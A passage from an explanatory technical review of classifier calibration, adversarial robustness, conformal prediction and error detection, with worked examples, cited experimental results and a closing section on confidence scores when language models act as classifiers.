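| Long training with a modern recipe | 0.12, 0.41 | 0.0044, 0.0026 |
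| Vision-language model | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.0044, 0.0337 |

The long training recipe seems to improve both calibration and robustness, but most of its gain in robustness may not be real. Under a stronger set of attacks, the average score rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, whereas adversarially trained networks scored 0.68. The two properties diverge more clearly with the larger training set, which improved calibration substantially but made Transformers somewhat easier to attack.

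### Attacks on confidence

A robust radius guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within it, but constrains the confidence only loosely. The instance has the same radius in the original logistic classifier and the scaled one. Moving it 0.9 towards the boundary doesn't change its class in either, but lowers its confidence from 0.73 to 0.52 in the original and from 0.993 to 0.62 in the scaled version.

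*Calibration attacks* make small changes to inputs that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted class, so monitoring accuracy alone won't detect them. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that sets prices using predicted default risk. If an attack distorts those predictions, the lender may charge too little and suffer unexpected losses, or charge too much and lose customers.

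Such an attack could also prevent a woman from being referred. Lowering her predicted probability of malignancy from 0.2 to 0.05 would leave her predicted class as "benign" but put her below the referral threshold of 0.1.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, work out how bad the damage could be. The worst case is for every correct prediction to have the lowest possible confidence and every wrong one to have a confidence of 1. With K classes, the predicted class must have a probability of at least 1/K. If the classifier has an accuracy of q, the ECE in the worst case is

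q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K.

A classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy could therefore reach an ECE of 0.91 without changing a single answer.

Real attacks achieve less than this, but they can still greatly increase calibration error. A ResNet-50 that classified about 88% of CIFAR-100 images correctly had an ECE of 0.052 before the attack and 0.606 after it. Attacks that only raised confidence brought the ECE to 0.124. They could not raise it much further, because confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate, which was about 0.12. An accurate classifier can therefore be much more underconfident than overconfident, though overconfidence may still be worse for the people affected by its errors.

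Robust training gives calibration some protection against attacks. In Emde and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2/255 raised the standard network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, while the adversarially trained network's rose only from 9.0% to 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the standard network's error from 3.1% to 18.8%, but the adversarially trained network already had an error of 20.7% before any attack.

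Ordinary recalibration offers almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 network with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.034 on unaltered images and 0.643 under attack. With adversarial training, the ECE under attack was 0.431, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88% to 79%.

Their own defence, which maps low confidence scores to higher ones, kept the ECE under attack to 0.218. It is based on the assumptions that an accurate classifier is usually right and that an attacker will do most harm by lowering its confidence. But it must also raise scores that are low for good reason, such as those for ambiguous images.

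### A limit on the damage

Emde and colleagues introduced *certified calibration*, which limits how bad calibration can become when every input may change by up to a given distance. It starts from a smoothed classifier, whose prediction is a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Such a classifier can have two certificates for each image. One guarantees that the predicted class will not change within that distance, and the other gives lower and upper limits on confidence.

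For the Brier score, the rest is easy. Because the class is fixed, each prediction stays right or wrong whatever the attacker does. The worst case is for every correct prediction to fall to its lower limit and every wrong one to rise to its upper limit. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.8 for ten images and is right about eight of them, and the limits are 0.7 and 0.9. Before an attack, the Brier score is

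(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16.

In the worst case, it is

(8 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.234.

The ECE can rise much more. It is 0 before the attack, since confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. The attack moves the eight correct predictions to a bin at 0.7, where accuracy is 1, and the two wrong ones to a bin at 0.9, where accuracy is 0. This raises the ECE to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, although no confidence score moved by more than 0.1.

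The worst case for the Brier score is not always the worst for the ECE. Suppose the limits are 0.81 and 0.89, and both fall in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The Brier score is worst when the correct predictions fall to 0.81 and the wrong ones rise to 0.89, but the mean confidence is then 0.826, only 0.026 above the accuracy of 0.8. If all ten predictions rise to 0.89, the gap is 0.09. Finding the worst ECE therefore requires choosing each prediction's bin as well as its exact confidence.

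Emde and colleagues search for this combination numerically, so their limit on the ECE is only approximate. It could be too low if the search misses the worst combination, or too high if no change to the images can produce all those confidence scores at once. Their limit on the Brier score has no search error, but it also assumes that every score can reach its limit.

The table gives results for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the networks had extra training on images altered by calibration attacks.

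| Distance | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

These errors are for images whose predicted class is certified not to change within that distance, but the probability assigned to that class may be almost meaningless. The extra training helps at larger distances without lowering certified accuracy, but it made a difference of only 1–2% on ImageNet.

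### Training for both at once

*LiST* describes a training method that aims for both robustness and calibration by adjusting the Lipschitz constant. The logistic example shows why this constant affects both. If the total weight is limited to 1, no instance at distance 1 from the boundary can have a confidence above 0.73, which is too low if the classifier is correct on 95% of such cases. A looser limit allows higher confidence but guarantees a smaller radius for the same score.

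Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different fixed constants. Certified accuracy in the table is for a distance of 0.14.

| Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | ECE | Main tendency | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | Underconfident | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | Underconfident | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | Underconfident | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | Overconfident | 30.8% |
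| 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | Overconfident | 0.8% |

This is the cleanest evidence on the question because the networks differ mainly in one setting, the constant. Tightening it from 128 to about 32 improved robustness and brought calibration to its best level. Tightening it further, to 4, doubled certified accuracy to its peak but made calibration much worse.

LiST finds the well-calibrated constant automatically. After each pass through the training data, it calculates the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on a held-out tenth of the data, then divides the constant by T. The constant shrinks if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and grows if it is underconfident (T below 1). It settles when T reaches 1, which means no correction is necessary. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, LiST ended within 3% of the same constant, about 35.

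The resulting network had an accuracy of 86.6%, an ECE of 0.8% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%. Chiron and colleagues also changed the training loss to demand a larger gap between the top two outputs. This raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and kept the ECE low, at 1.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 76.9%. A developer can therefore choose a more robust network and still have it calibrated, but it will be less accurate.

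Their comparison with adversarial training makes LiST look somewhat better than it should, because they did not recalibrate the adversarially trained network, which had an ECE of 7.7%. Temperature scaling could probably remove much of that error without reducing robustness. The same network kept 61.9% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5, compared with 43.3% for LiST, and was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. LiST's clearer advantages are that its robustness comes with a proof and that it needs no separate recalibration step.

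### Conformal sets under attack

Attacks also break the guarantee of conformal prediction, because an attacker who alters only the new cases makes them differ from the labelled cases that set the threshold. (Researchers call the labelled cases a "calibration set", but the word has nothing to do with whether probabilities match frequencies.)

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, propose attacking the labelled cases too. An attack lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the right class, which raises the threshold and lets more classes into each set. In the earlier three-class example, a patient had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.75 admitted only "benign" and "borderline". If attacks on the labelled cases raised the threshold to 0.9, her set would also include "malignant".

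If both groups of cases undergo the same kind of attack at the same strength, they again follow one pattern and the 90% guarantee returns. But a hospital would not know the strength in advance. Qian and Xing therefore accept coverage within a band around the target, such as 88% to 92%, and ask which attack strengths keep it there. Their theory predicts that stronger attacks on the labelled cases move this range of strengths upwards without widening it. In their experiments on photographs and handwritten digits, the range also widened.

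A developer who prepares for a strong attack that never comes will get prediction sets larger than necessary. Adversarial training reduces this excess. On all four data sets, adversarially trained networks produced much smaller prediction sets under attack than ordinary networks did. A robust network gives more probability to the right class when someone alters the image, so fewer wrong classes are included.

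Coverage in these experiments depends on guessing the attack correctly. Qian and Xing used the same simple attack method to train the networks, set the thresholds and test the results. A more effective attack of the same size could push coverage below the band.

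## Which measure best separates right from wrong predictions?

A hospital that can't review every prediction has to choose which ones to send to a specialist. It could pick those with the lowest confidence, the highest entropy, the most disagreement within an ensemble or the smallest robust radius. Each measure may rank the predictions differently. *Error detection* means ranking predictions so that the wrong ones are rated least trustworthy. Since only the order matters, researchers can compare measures that are otherwise very different.

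### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for six patients, and is wrong about the patients at 0.55 and 0.8. A specialist takes over the cases one by one, starting with the lowest confidence. The table shows how often the classifier is right about the patients who remain.

| Patients sent to the specialist | Right among the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
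| 0 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of cases rejected. The area under it is the average of these accuracies, here 0.81. Rejecting both errors first would give an area of 0.91, and rejecting cases in random order would give 0.67 on average, which is the classifier's overall accuracy.

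The *risk-coverage curve* shows the error rate among the cases the classifier keeps, so a lower area under it (AURC) is better. The AURC is 1 minus the other area, or 0.19.

A third score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction ranks as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one. The example has two wrong predictions and four right ones, which make eight pairs. The error at 0.55 ranks below all four right predictions and the error at 0.8 ranks below two, so the AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

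Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, warn that the AURC mixes the quality of the order with the accuracy of the classifier. A classifier with 98% accuracy and a random order has an AURC of 0.0200, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.0215 of a classifier with 80% accuracy and a perfect order. Shin and Kim therefore subtract the area that a perfect order would have. In the example with six patients, this leaves 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10. The correction is unnecessary when comparing measures on one classifier, because the accuracy is the same for all.

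### Why calibration does not settle the question

A classifier that gives every woman the base rate of 0.37 is calibrated, but it can't rank them. They all get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A badly calibrated classifier can also rank well. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the calibration error but not the order of the patients.

Grouping loss is part of the reason a calibrated score can fail to detect errors. In the earlier example, a calibrated cancer score of 0.6 covers two equal groups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which 20% do. The classifier predicts cancer for all of them, and because everyone has the same score, it can't be used to separate right predictions from wrong ones. A measure that only identified the patient's group would have an AUROC of 0.92, since all the errors are in the lower-risk group.

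*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) measures calibration and error detection separately in classifiers that judge the sentiment of a text towards a named person or organisation. Across its test sets, the expected calibration error ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points, and the AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.82.

In *Understanding Software Defect Prediction*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 16 classifiers on 36 data sets of software modules and found that some separated defective from clean modules well but still had large calibration errors. This related result concerns how well classifiers rank defective modules above clean ones, whereas error detection ranks a classifier's own predictions by whether they are right.

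### Does recalibration change the order?

Recalibration can reorder predictions by confidence, even with two classes. Suppose a classifier underestimates the probability of malignancy, and its developer adds 0.5 to every patient's log-odds of malignancy. Confidence in one patient's "malignant" prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.79, while confidence in another's "benign" prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.65, so the "malignant" prediction now ranks higher.

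With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. Dividing the network's raw outputs by 0.5 turns a prediction of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 into one with a confidence of 0.70, while a prediction of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 rises to 0.75. The first prediction gains less because its close second class, at 0.39, matters more as the distribution gets sharper.

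In practice, temperature scaling seems to have a tiny effect on the AUROC of confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured it in 48 runs with image networks on four data sets. The AUROCs before scaling were 0.883, 0.950, 0.892 and 0.778, and scaling changed only the second, to 0.951.

A developer can improve error detection by choosing the temperature for that purpose instead of for calibration. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) compared plain confidence with ODIN, a method that in their set-up differed only in having an adjustable temperature. They chose the temperature that gave the best AURC on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.913 for one network and from 0.924 to 0.926 for another, but on ImageNet it didn't change. This procedure doesn't ensure that the resulting probabilities are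 calibrated.

There is little evidence for other kinds of recalibration. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports a benefit on a related task, finding training cases with the wrong label. It recalibrates with either a rising curve fitted to the data or an S-shaped curve, and notes that either can reorder the cases. A fitted curve may also lose information by turning different scores into ties. The present evidence supports recalibrating to get better probabilities, but not expecting a better ranking.

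### Eight measures on 14 small data sets

Detavernier and De Bock (March 2026) made the most direct comparison of robustness and uncertainty, using 14 public data sets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and exam results. Each data set had between 148 and 3,000 cases, and most had two classes.

Six of the eight measures were uncertainty measures: the margin, the entropy, one minus the confidence, and the total, aleatoric and epistemic entropy of an ensemble of ten models, each trained on a random resample of the training data. The other two were the global robustness measure, which contaminates the whole learned distribution, and the local one, which contaminates each part of the model separately.

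They scored each measure by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The local measure was the best of the eight measures on six of the 14 data sets for naive Bayes classifiers and on seven for generative forests. They then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training on only 50 cases and replacing each feature value with a wrong one 20% of the time. The local measure was then the best on nine data sets.

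Counting wins hides the size of the differences. The table averages the areas over the 14 data sets for five of the measures.

| Measure | Naive Bayes | Generative forests | Naive Bayes, 50 noisy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.893 | 0.847 | 0.829 |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 0.896 | 0.879 | 0.834 |
| Epistemic part | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.801 |
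| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.842 |

In the standard naive Bayes test, local robustness has the most wins but a lower average than plain confidence. It beats the best uncertainty measure six times, each time by less than one percentage point, and its worst losses are by four and six points. It does better with generative forests, but about two thirds of its average lead over total entropy comes from two closely related data sets on Portuguese school students.

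The global measure does poorly. It was never the best in either standard test, and on a set of heart scans its area was 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the best uncertainty measure.

Detavernier and De Bock report no significance tests, and many of the differences are too small to trust without them. On the smallest data set, which has about 59 test cases, local robustness beats entropy for naive Bayes by 0.002. Moving one wrong prediction four places near the middle of the list would change the result by about as much.

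The result with 50 noisy cases is the most persuasive, because it averages seven random samples and fits the theory that robustness helps most when the model is likely to be wrong. But even in that result, local robustness beat total entropy on ten data sets and lost on four. If the two measures were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

In an earlier version of the study, from December 2025, Detavernier and De Bock compared the measures for naive Bayes on largely the same data and saw "no clear winner". Entropy and local robustness switched order between the two versions on four of the 14 data sets. All four have fewer than 750 cases, so a different random split alone may explain the changes.

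Lassance and De Bock got a less favourable result for the local measure of generative forests. Averaged over 15 random splits of each data set, their own measure, the limit on odds, gave better accuracy-rejection curves than the local measure. On data about university students, the local measure was a poor indicator of accuracy. With two classes, the limit on odds ranks cases exactly as confidence does, so the local measure may not reliably beat confidence either.

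### Averaging two rankings

Detavernier and De Bock also combine the two approaches. They rank the cases once by uncertainty and once by robustness, then take a weighted average of each case's two positions. If a patient is 10th by uncertainty and 40th by robustness, her average position with equal weights is 25. They choose the weight for each data set from the training data, with cross-validation to limit overfitting.

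They conclude that the combination wins in most cases, but this counts ties as wins. For naive Bayes, combining aleatoric entropy with local robustness beat both measures on four data sets, tied with the better one on four and lost to it on six. For generative forests, they combined local robustness with total entropy, which beat both measures on two data sets, tied with the better one on nine and lost to it on three. On 12 of the 14 data sets for generative forests, the chosen weight was 0 or 1, so the method used only one of the two measures, and on three of those it used the worse one.

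For naive Bayes, combining aleatoric entropy with the global measure worked better than combining it with the local one, even though the global measure does badly alone. The combination beat both of its component measures on eight of the 14 data sets. It probably helps because the global measure depends on how common the patient's features are as well as on the margin. The entropy already covers most of the information in the margin, so the combination mainly adds information about rarity. The gains were small, with the average area rising from 0.894 for aleatoric entropy alone to 0.897 for the combination.

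### Robust radius as an error detector

Yan and Weng tested whether wrong predictions on images lie closer to the boundary between classes. To estimate this distance, they work out which way to nudge each colour value to weaken the prediction most, then search for the smallest such nudge that changes the class. A faster version assumes that the network's outputs change linearly and calculates where the class would change. It processes 825 images a second, compared with 952 for confidence alone, and detects errors almost as well as the full search.

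They also developed radius-aware training, which pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. OpenMix, a competing training method, needs at least 300,000 extra images.

| Data and network | Ordinary network, confidence | OpenMix | Radius-aware network, confidence | Radius-aware network, radius |
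|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The last two columns can be compared directly because they come from the same network. The radius is better than confidence on CIFAR-10, about equal on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet. Much of the improvement over the ordinary network comes from the training, which also helps plain confidence. But the radius has some value of its own, since on an ordinary WideResNet-28 it reached 0.926 on CIFAR-10, ahead of both confidence and ODIN.

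Yan and Weng found that all the scores get worse at separating right from wrong among highly confident predictions, but the radius worsens least. The radius also performed best on each of 15 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 image.

The results with adversarial training show why making a network more robust does not necessarily make its errors easier to detect. The table gives the median radius for a ResNet-18, in units of 0.0001. "Reversed" training moves every image towards the boundary.

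| Training | Median radius, right predictions | Median radius, wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training multiplied the median radius by 3.7 for right predictions and by 2.9 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped as much as before. If a hospital switched to the robust network and kept the old network's cut-off, it would accept more wrong predictions, because their radii would be larger too.

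This result does not hold for every network. Yan and Weng explain their method by the failure of adversarial training on the ResNet-18, but on the larger WideResNet-28, adversarial training raised the AUROC of the radius from 0.926 to 0.955. Radius-aware training reached 0.959, a gap of 0.004, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Confident errors

Ranking predictions from least to most confident puts confident errors at the end of the list, where reviewers are least likely to look. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) search for these errors by comparing each image's attack distance with its confidence. They fit a curve that gives the typical distance at each level of confidence, then ask a person to label the images that fall furthest below it. An image classified with 0.95 confidence that a very small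 change can flip is more suspicious than one classified with 0.7 confidence at the same distance.

Even a calibrated classifier makes some errors. Among 20 predictions with confidence 0.9, you would expect two. Bennette and colleagues therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores, so eight errors among those 20 predictions would give a ratio of 4. They also applied temperature scaling to the classifiers beforehand to make general overconfidence a less likely explanation for the results.

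One classifier had to tell cats from dogs after training without any black cats. The search found about four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 images it selected, and the ratio was still above 2 after 50 images. For random selection and three other methods, the ratio stayed close to 1. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which suggests that the network had learned to associate light colours with cats.

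This is another form of grouping loss, because among predictions with the same confidence, those for images with a small attack distance are wrong more often. But the search does not replace confidence as a general ranking, since choosing the least confident predictions found more errors in total, as expected. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) extends the method to data other than images and again finds more errors among confident predictions than their scores imply.

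Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, also find that confident errors cluster in small regions, and that ranking by confidence misses most of them. A ranking based mainly on stability worked best where predictions were fragile, while a learned combination of several signals did better elsewhere. For a hospital, such a search is probably useful for auditing a classifier before relying on it, since one cluster can reveal a type of patient missing from the training data.

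### When plain confidence is hard to beat

Plain confidence is still usually the best measure, despite many proposed alternatives. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 benchmark in which confidence remained the best score across many data sets and networks. Recent comparisons mostly agree, at least for ordinary images. In a small test on CIFAR-10, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.923 for confidence and 0.822 for an image's distance to the training data, measured inside the network. Combining the distance with confidence and entropy gave 0.881, lower than confidence alone.

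Kalita and Singh tested stability under harmless changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur or a little noise. They scored each prediction by how often its class stayed the same under six such changes and how much its confidence shifted. Across the 16 network set-ups in their main comparison, this score had an average AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

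Their explanation is that a small change flips the class only if the top two outputs were already close, and confidence largely reflects that gap. Stability added little beyond this. Within groups of images with similar gaps, wrong predictions moved barely more than right ones, and the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

This does not necessarily contradict the success of the robust radius on CIFAR-10, because the two measures test different things. The radius depends on how quickly the gap closes in the most harmful direction, and six mild changes are unlikely to include one in that direction.

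The results differ when something has distorted the confidence itself. On images with added noise, where the networks were overconfident by 38 percentage points on average, the stability score beat the gap between the top two outputs by 0.05 to 0.11. Checking only whether a slight blur changes the prediction worked better still (0.878 against 0.753), since blur removes some of the noise.

Deliberate attacks distort confidence even more. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, confidence had an AUROC of 0.32, so wrong predictions tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The stability score had an AUROC of 0.87.

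Kalita and Singh also combined stability with confidence. This improved the ranking on noisy images by 0.13 when they fitted the combination to labelled images with the same noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images. The larger gain would be hard to achieve in a hospital, which would rarely have labelled examples of a problem it hasn't met yet.

Shin and Kim ran the largest of these comparisons under distribution shift. They tested confidence and 18 other published scores on ImageNet networks, using images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, a set of unusually difficult photographs and a set of artistic renditions. The table shows the average AUROC of selected scores over these 77 conditions for three of the networks.

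| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore (compares distances to different classes) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Energy (combines the raw outputs) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Deep kNN (distance to similar training images) | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY (their own score) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Most of the alternatives are clearly worse than confidence, and Deep kNN is close to guessing for two of the networks. Developers designed many of these scores to spot images that belong to none of the classes. A misclassified image of a cat still belongs to one of the classes, so its distance from the training data may be ordinary.

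CANARY adds to confidence only information that confidence lacks. It takes the features just before the network's final layer and removes the main directions of variation, which mostly separate the classes. It then measures how unusual the remainder is compared with training images of the predicted class, and combines the result with confidence. Across five networks, CANARY's AUROC matched or beat that of confidence in 379 of 385 conditions and was negligibly lower in the other six.

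Its gains are small too, from 0.001 to 0.009 in the table. They are largest for EfficientNet-B4, where confidence is weakest. Shin and Kim find the same pattern across nine networks. A developer can therefore judge whether a more elaborate score is worth trying by checking how well confidence detects errors on familiar images.

The global robustness measure also seemed to add information about rarity to the combined rankings on small data sets. In both cases, a signal that ranks predictions badly on its own helps a little when combined with confidence or entropy, which mostly determines the ranking. Results may be less predictable for medical images. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical image classifiers under distribution shift in which no single score was best everywhere.

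### How many cases would a specialist have to review?

Even with an AUROC of 0.86, catching most errors can mean reviewing many correct predictions. Yan and Weng also report the share of right predictions that a cut-off would reject if it caught 95% of the wrong ones. This share is 46% for the ordinary ImageNet network, which is 76% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.864 for confidence. Out of 1,000 images, a specialist would have to review about 576, including 226 of the 238 errors. The network would be right about 97% of the remaining 424.

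The radius improves this trade-off on CIFAR-10 but worsens it on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, catching 95% of errors by confidence with the ordinary WideResNet-28 means rejecting 59% of the right predictions. Switching to the radius-aware version and its radius lowers that share to 14%. On ImageNet, switching to the radius-aware network and its radius raises the share from 46% to 53%.

Catching errors helps only if the next step corrects them. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* treats correction as a separate question and points out that a system can rank its errors well without improving the final decisions. If the scans the classifier is uncertain about are also ambiguous to the specialist, the review may correct few diagnoses.

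The ranking may not carry over to a new setting either. Peng and colleagues compared average uncertainty with performance across classifiers and found several relationships that weakened or reversed when they moved a classifier to a different software project. These results concern whole classifiers, but they are a good reason for a hospital to check any ranking on its own patients with known diagnoses before deciding which predictions to leave unreviewed.

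## Do the distinctions hold when a language model classifies?

Language models now label text for researchers, grade answers and screen content for online platforms. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use one as a classifier, a developer writes a *prompt* with the case, the question and the possible labels, and reads the label from the answer. The four notions still apply, but the classifier is the model together with its prompt, and a single answer can have several different confidence scores.

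### Three sources of confidence

Suppose a prompt contains the report on the woman's ultrasound scan and asks for "A" (malignant) or "B" (benign).

The *token probability* is the probability the model gives to "A" as the next token. If "A" gets 0.63 and "B" gets 0.27, the developer divides both by their sum to get 0.7 and 0.3. This is a predicted distribution, so its entropy measures its sharpness, and checking its calibration requires outcomes. Many companies don't release these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, used 19 language models through commercial services and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

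The *stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Even a figure such as "90%" is generated text, and it need not match either the token probability or the share of correct answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found internal signals in a Gemma model that explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities could explain.

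*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers that give the same label. Answers can differ because the model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the model gives the label immediately, agreement is a noisy estimate of the label's token probability. If it writes out its reasoning first, agreement also depends on how often different lines of reasoning reach the same label. In both cases, agreement measures sharpness, or how concentrated the answers are. Unlike an ensemble of ten models, ten samples come from one model and one prompt, so they can all share the same mistake.

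Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, a model with a token probability of 0.7 for "A" would answer "A" ten times in a row 3% of the time. A temperature of 0.2 raises the odds to the fifth power, so the probability of "A" rises to 0.986 and the model would answer "A" ten times in a row 87% of the time.

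### Ten out of ten, 90% sure and a different answer

Suppose the model labels the woman's tumour "malignant" in 10 of 10 samples and outputs a confidence of 90%. The developer then rewords the question without changing its meaning, and the label becomes "benign".

The ten samples all agree, so their entropy is zero, which is as sharp as possible. But ten is a small sample. If the chance of "malignant" were only 0.74 on each draw, ten in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Checking whether the stated 90% is calibrated would take many patients with known diagnoses for whom the model also stated 90%. The label is not robust, because a change that didn't affect the correct answer still changed the label.

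These findings are compatible because all ten samples used the same wording. More samples would not have revealed the problem.

If the model also states 90% for "benign", its two answers imply probabilities of malignancy of 0.9 and 0.1. Whatever the true class probability is, at least one of them is off by 0.4 or more. The developer can tell that there is a large error about this patient without knowing her diagnosis, but can't tell which answer contains it. As with two models that disagree, this is a good reason to have someone review the case.

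### Which score is better calibrated?

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared all three sources on content screening. Six open models decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and stated their confidence from 1 to 10. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better for both.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, token after temperature scaling | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated | AURC, agreement of 5 samples |
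|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

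Stated confidence was better calibrated than the raw token probability for every model, but the token probability always ranked the errors better. After temperature scaling, which doesn't change the ranking, the token probability also had the lower ECE for five of the six models. A developer who has token probabilities and some labelled cases should therefore usually prefer the token probabilities to stated confidence. Agreement among the five samples did poorly, partly because with two labels it can only be 3, 4 or 5 out of 5, so many cases tie.

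A single ECE can also hide a large difference between classes. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items with high confidence.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki tested newer models on 18 social-science labelling tasks with 7,977 texts. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 had the best-calibrated stated confidence, with median ECEs between 0.066 and 0.075 across tasks. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each label instead of free text, had a median ECE of 0.157, which was lower than the medians for the stated confidence of the other 16 language models.

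A good median doesn't guarantee good calibration on a particular task. When Jev labeled empathy in peer-support conversations, its ECE was 0.538. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right only 38% of the time, almost the same as the base rate of 37%. An older model trained specifically on this task had done far better, so the conversations were not impossible to label.

Other recent models also vary widely. On a question-answering test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence for almost every answer. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Confidence that hardly varies is also of little use for deciding which answers to check. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had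 Brier scores of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The Brier score also depends on how much the models knew, so these differences are not due to calibration alone.

The calibration gap between stated confidence and token probability also depends on language. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

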